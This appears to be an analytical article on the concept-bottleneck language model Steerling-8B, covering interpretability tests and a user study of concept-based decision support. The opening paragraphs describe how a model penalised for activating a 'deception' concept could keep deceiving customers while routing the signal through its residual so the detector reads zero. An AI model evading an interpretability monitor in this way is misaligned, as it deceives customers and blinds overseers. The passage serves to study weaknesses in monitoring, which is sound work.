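Steerling-8B's concept loss gives the model less incentive to hide information, because failing to detect law in legal text, for example, increases the loss. The incentive changes if a developer penalises an activation. Suppose training rewards a model for persuading customers and penalises it whenever its "deception" concept is active. The model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by deceiving customers without activating the concept.

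In Steerling-8B's design, training would barely penalize hiding the concept. If the detector learns to output zero instead of *a*, the named part of the hidden state loses *ae* and the residual gains *ae*. The sum is unchanged, so the model writes the same text while the detector's output for deception is zero. Residual dropout discourages this only slightly. Freezing the detector would prevent this, but the transformer could still learn to represent deception in a form that the detector misses.

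Each concept's contribution to a logit is exact, but it covers only the last step, not the transformer layers that compute the activations.

Researchers can test how much of a decision passes through the named concepts by changing the input while holding those concepts' activations fixed. Suppose they rewrite a passage about a court to be about football, and the probability of "case" falls from 0.60 to 0.20. They then run the football version again with the named concepts' activations from the court version. If the probability returns to 0.60, the named concepts carried nearly all of the effect. If it rises only to 0.25, they carried little of it, even if their contributions to each logit were large. Researchers would still need post-hoc tools to find out how the earlier layers computed those activations.

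### Whether people decide better with concepts

A concept layer could pass all these tests and still not help the person using it. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, using small classifiers and 705 participants across two online experiments. In one, participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, they decided which of two sparrow species was shown in each photograph.

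Each classifier had a strict bottleneck of six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds. Everyone judged ten items and got no feedback on their answers. The researchers chose the items so that the classifier was right about eight of the ten. They assigned participants at random to one of four kinds of support:

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
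| None | 76% | 73% |
| The classifier's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With the emails, every kind of support improved accuracy, and the differences between them were not significant. But seeing the classifier's concepts helped people resist its mistakes. When the classifier was wrong, people who could see its concepts but not edit them judged correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. Letting people edit the concepts had no clear further benefit.

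With the sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without support, and neither did significantly better than the group that saw only the classifier's answer. The paper's claim that concepts can help people more than ordinary AI support depends on leaving out the 35% of participants who could edit concepts but never did. The remaining participants scored 86%, against 79% for those who saw only the answer, a barely significant difference (*p* = 0.049).

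People who choose to edit concepts may simply be more careful. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole effect, since excluding the same kind of participant from the email experiment made no difference. This supports their view a little, but careful people may have had less of an advantage with emails, where the task was familiar and the concepts were vague.

Participants changed wrong concepts more often than correct ones. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones, and with the emails, 22% and 9%. They were right about 88% of the sparrows for which they made an edit and 79% of the others. Editing made no difference to their accuracy on the emails.

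Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and people actively use them. This is reasonable, but the experiments can't show which condition matters most, because the sparrow task was less familiar than the email task, had clearer concepts and used images instead of text.

In both experiments, participants who edited concepts were less inclined than those who saw only the answer to agree that the system could outperform a novice. Seeing a classifier miss an obvious striped chest is a good reason to trust it less, and some distrust is useful when the classifier is wrong one time in five.

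These results are hard to extend to a general language model. Bogani and colleagues limited each classifier to six concepts to keep the task manageable, while Steerling-8B can use 32 named concepts and 128 unlabelled ones for a single token. An interface for such a model would have to show only a few of these, and a person could correct a mistake only if the concept behind it was among those shown.
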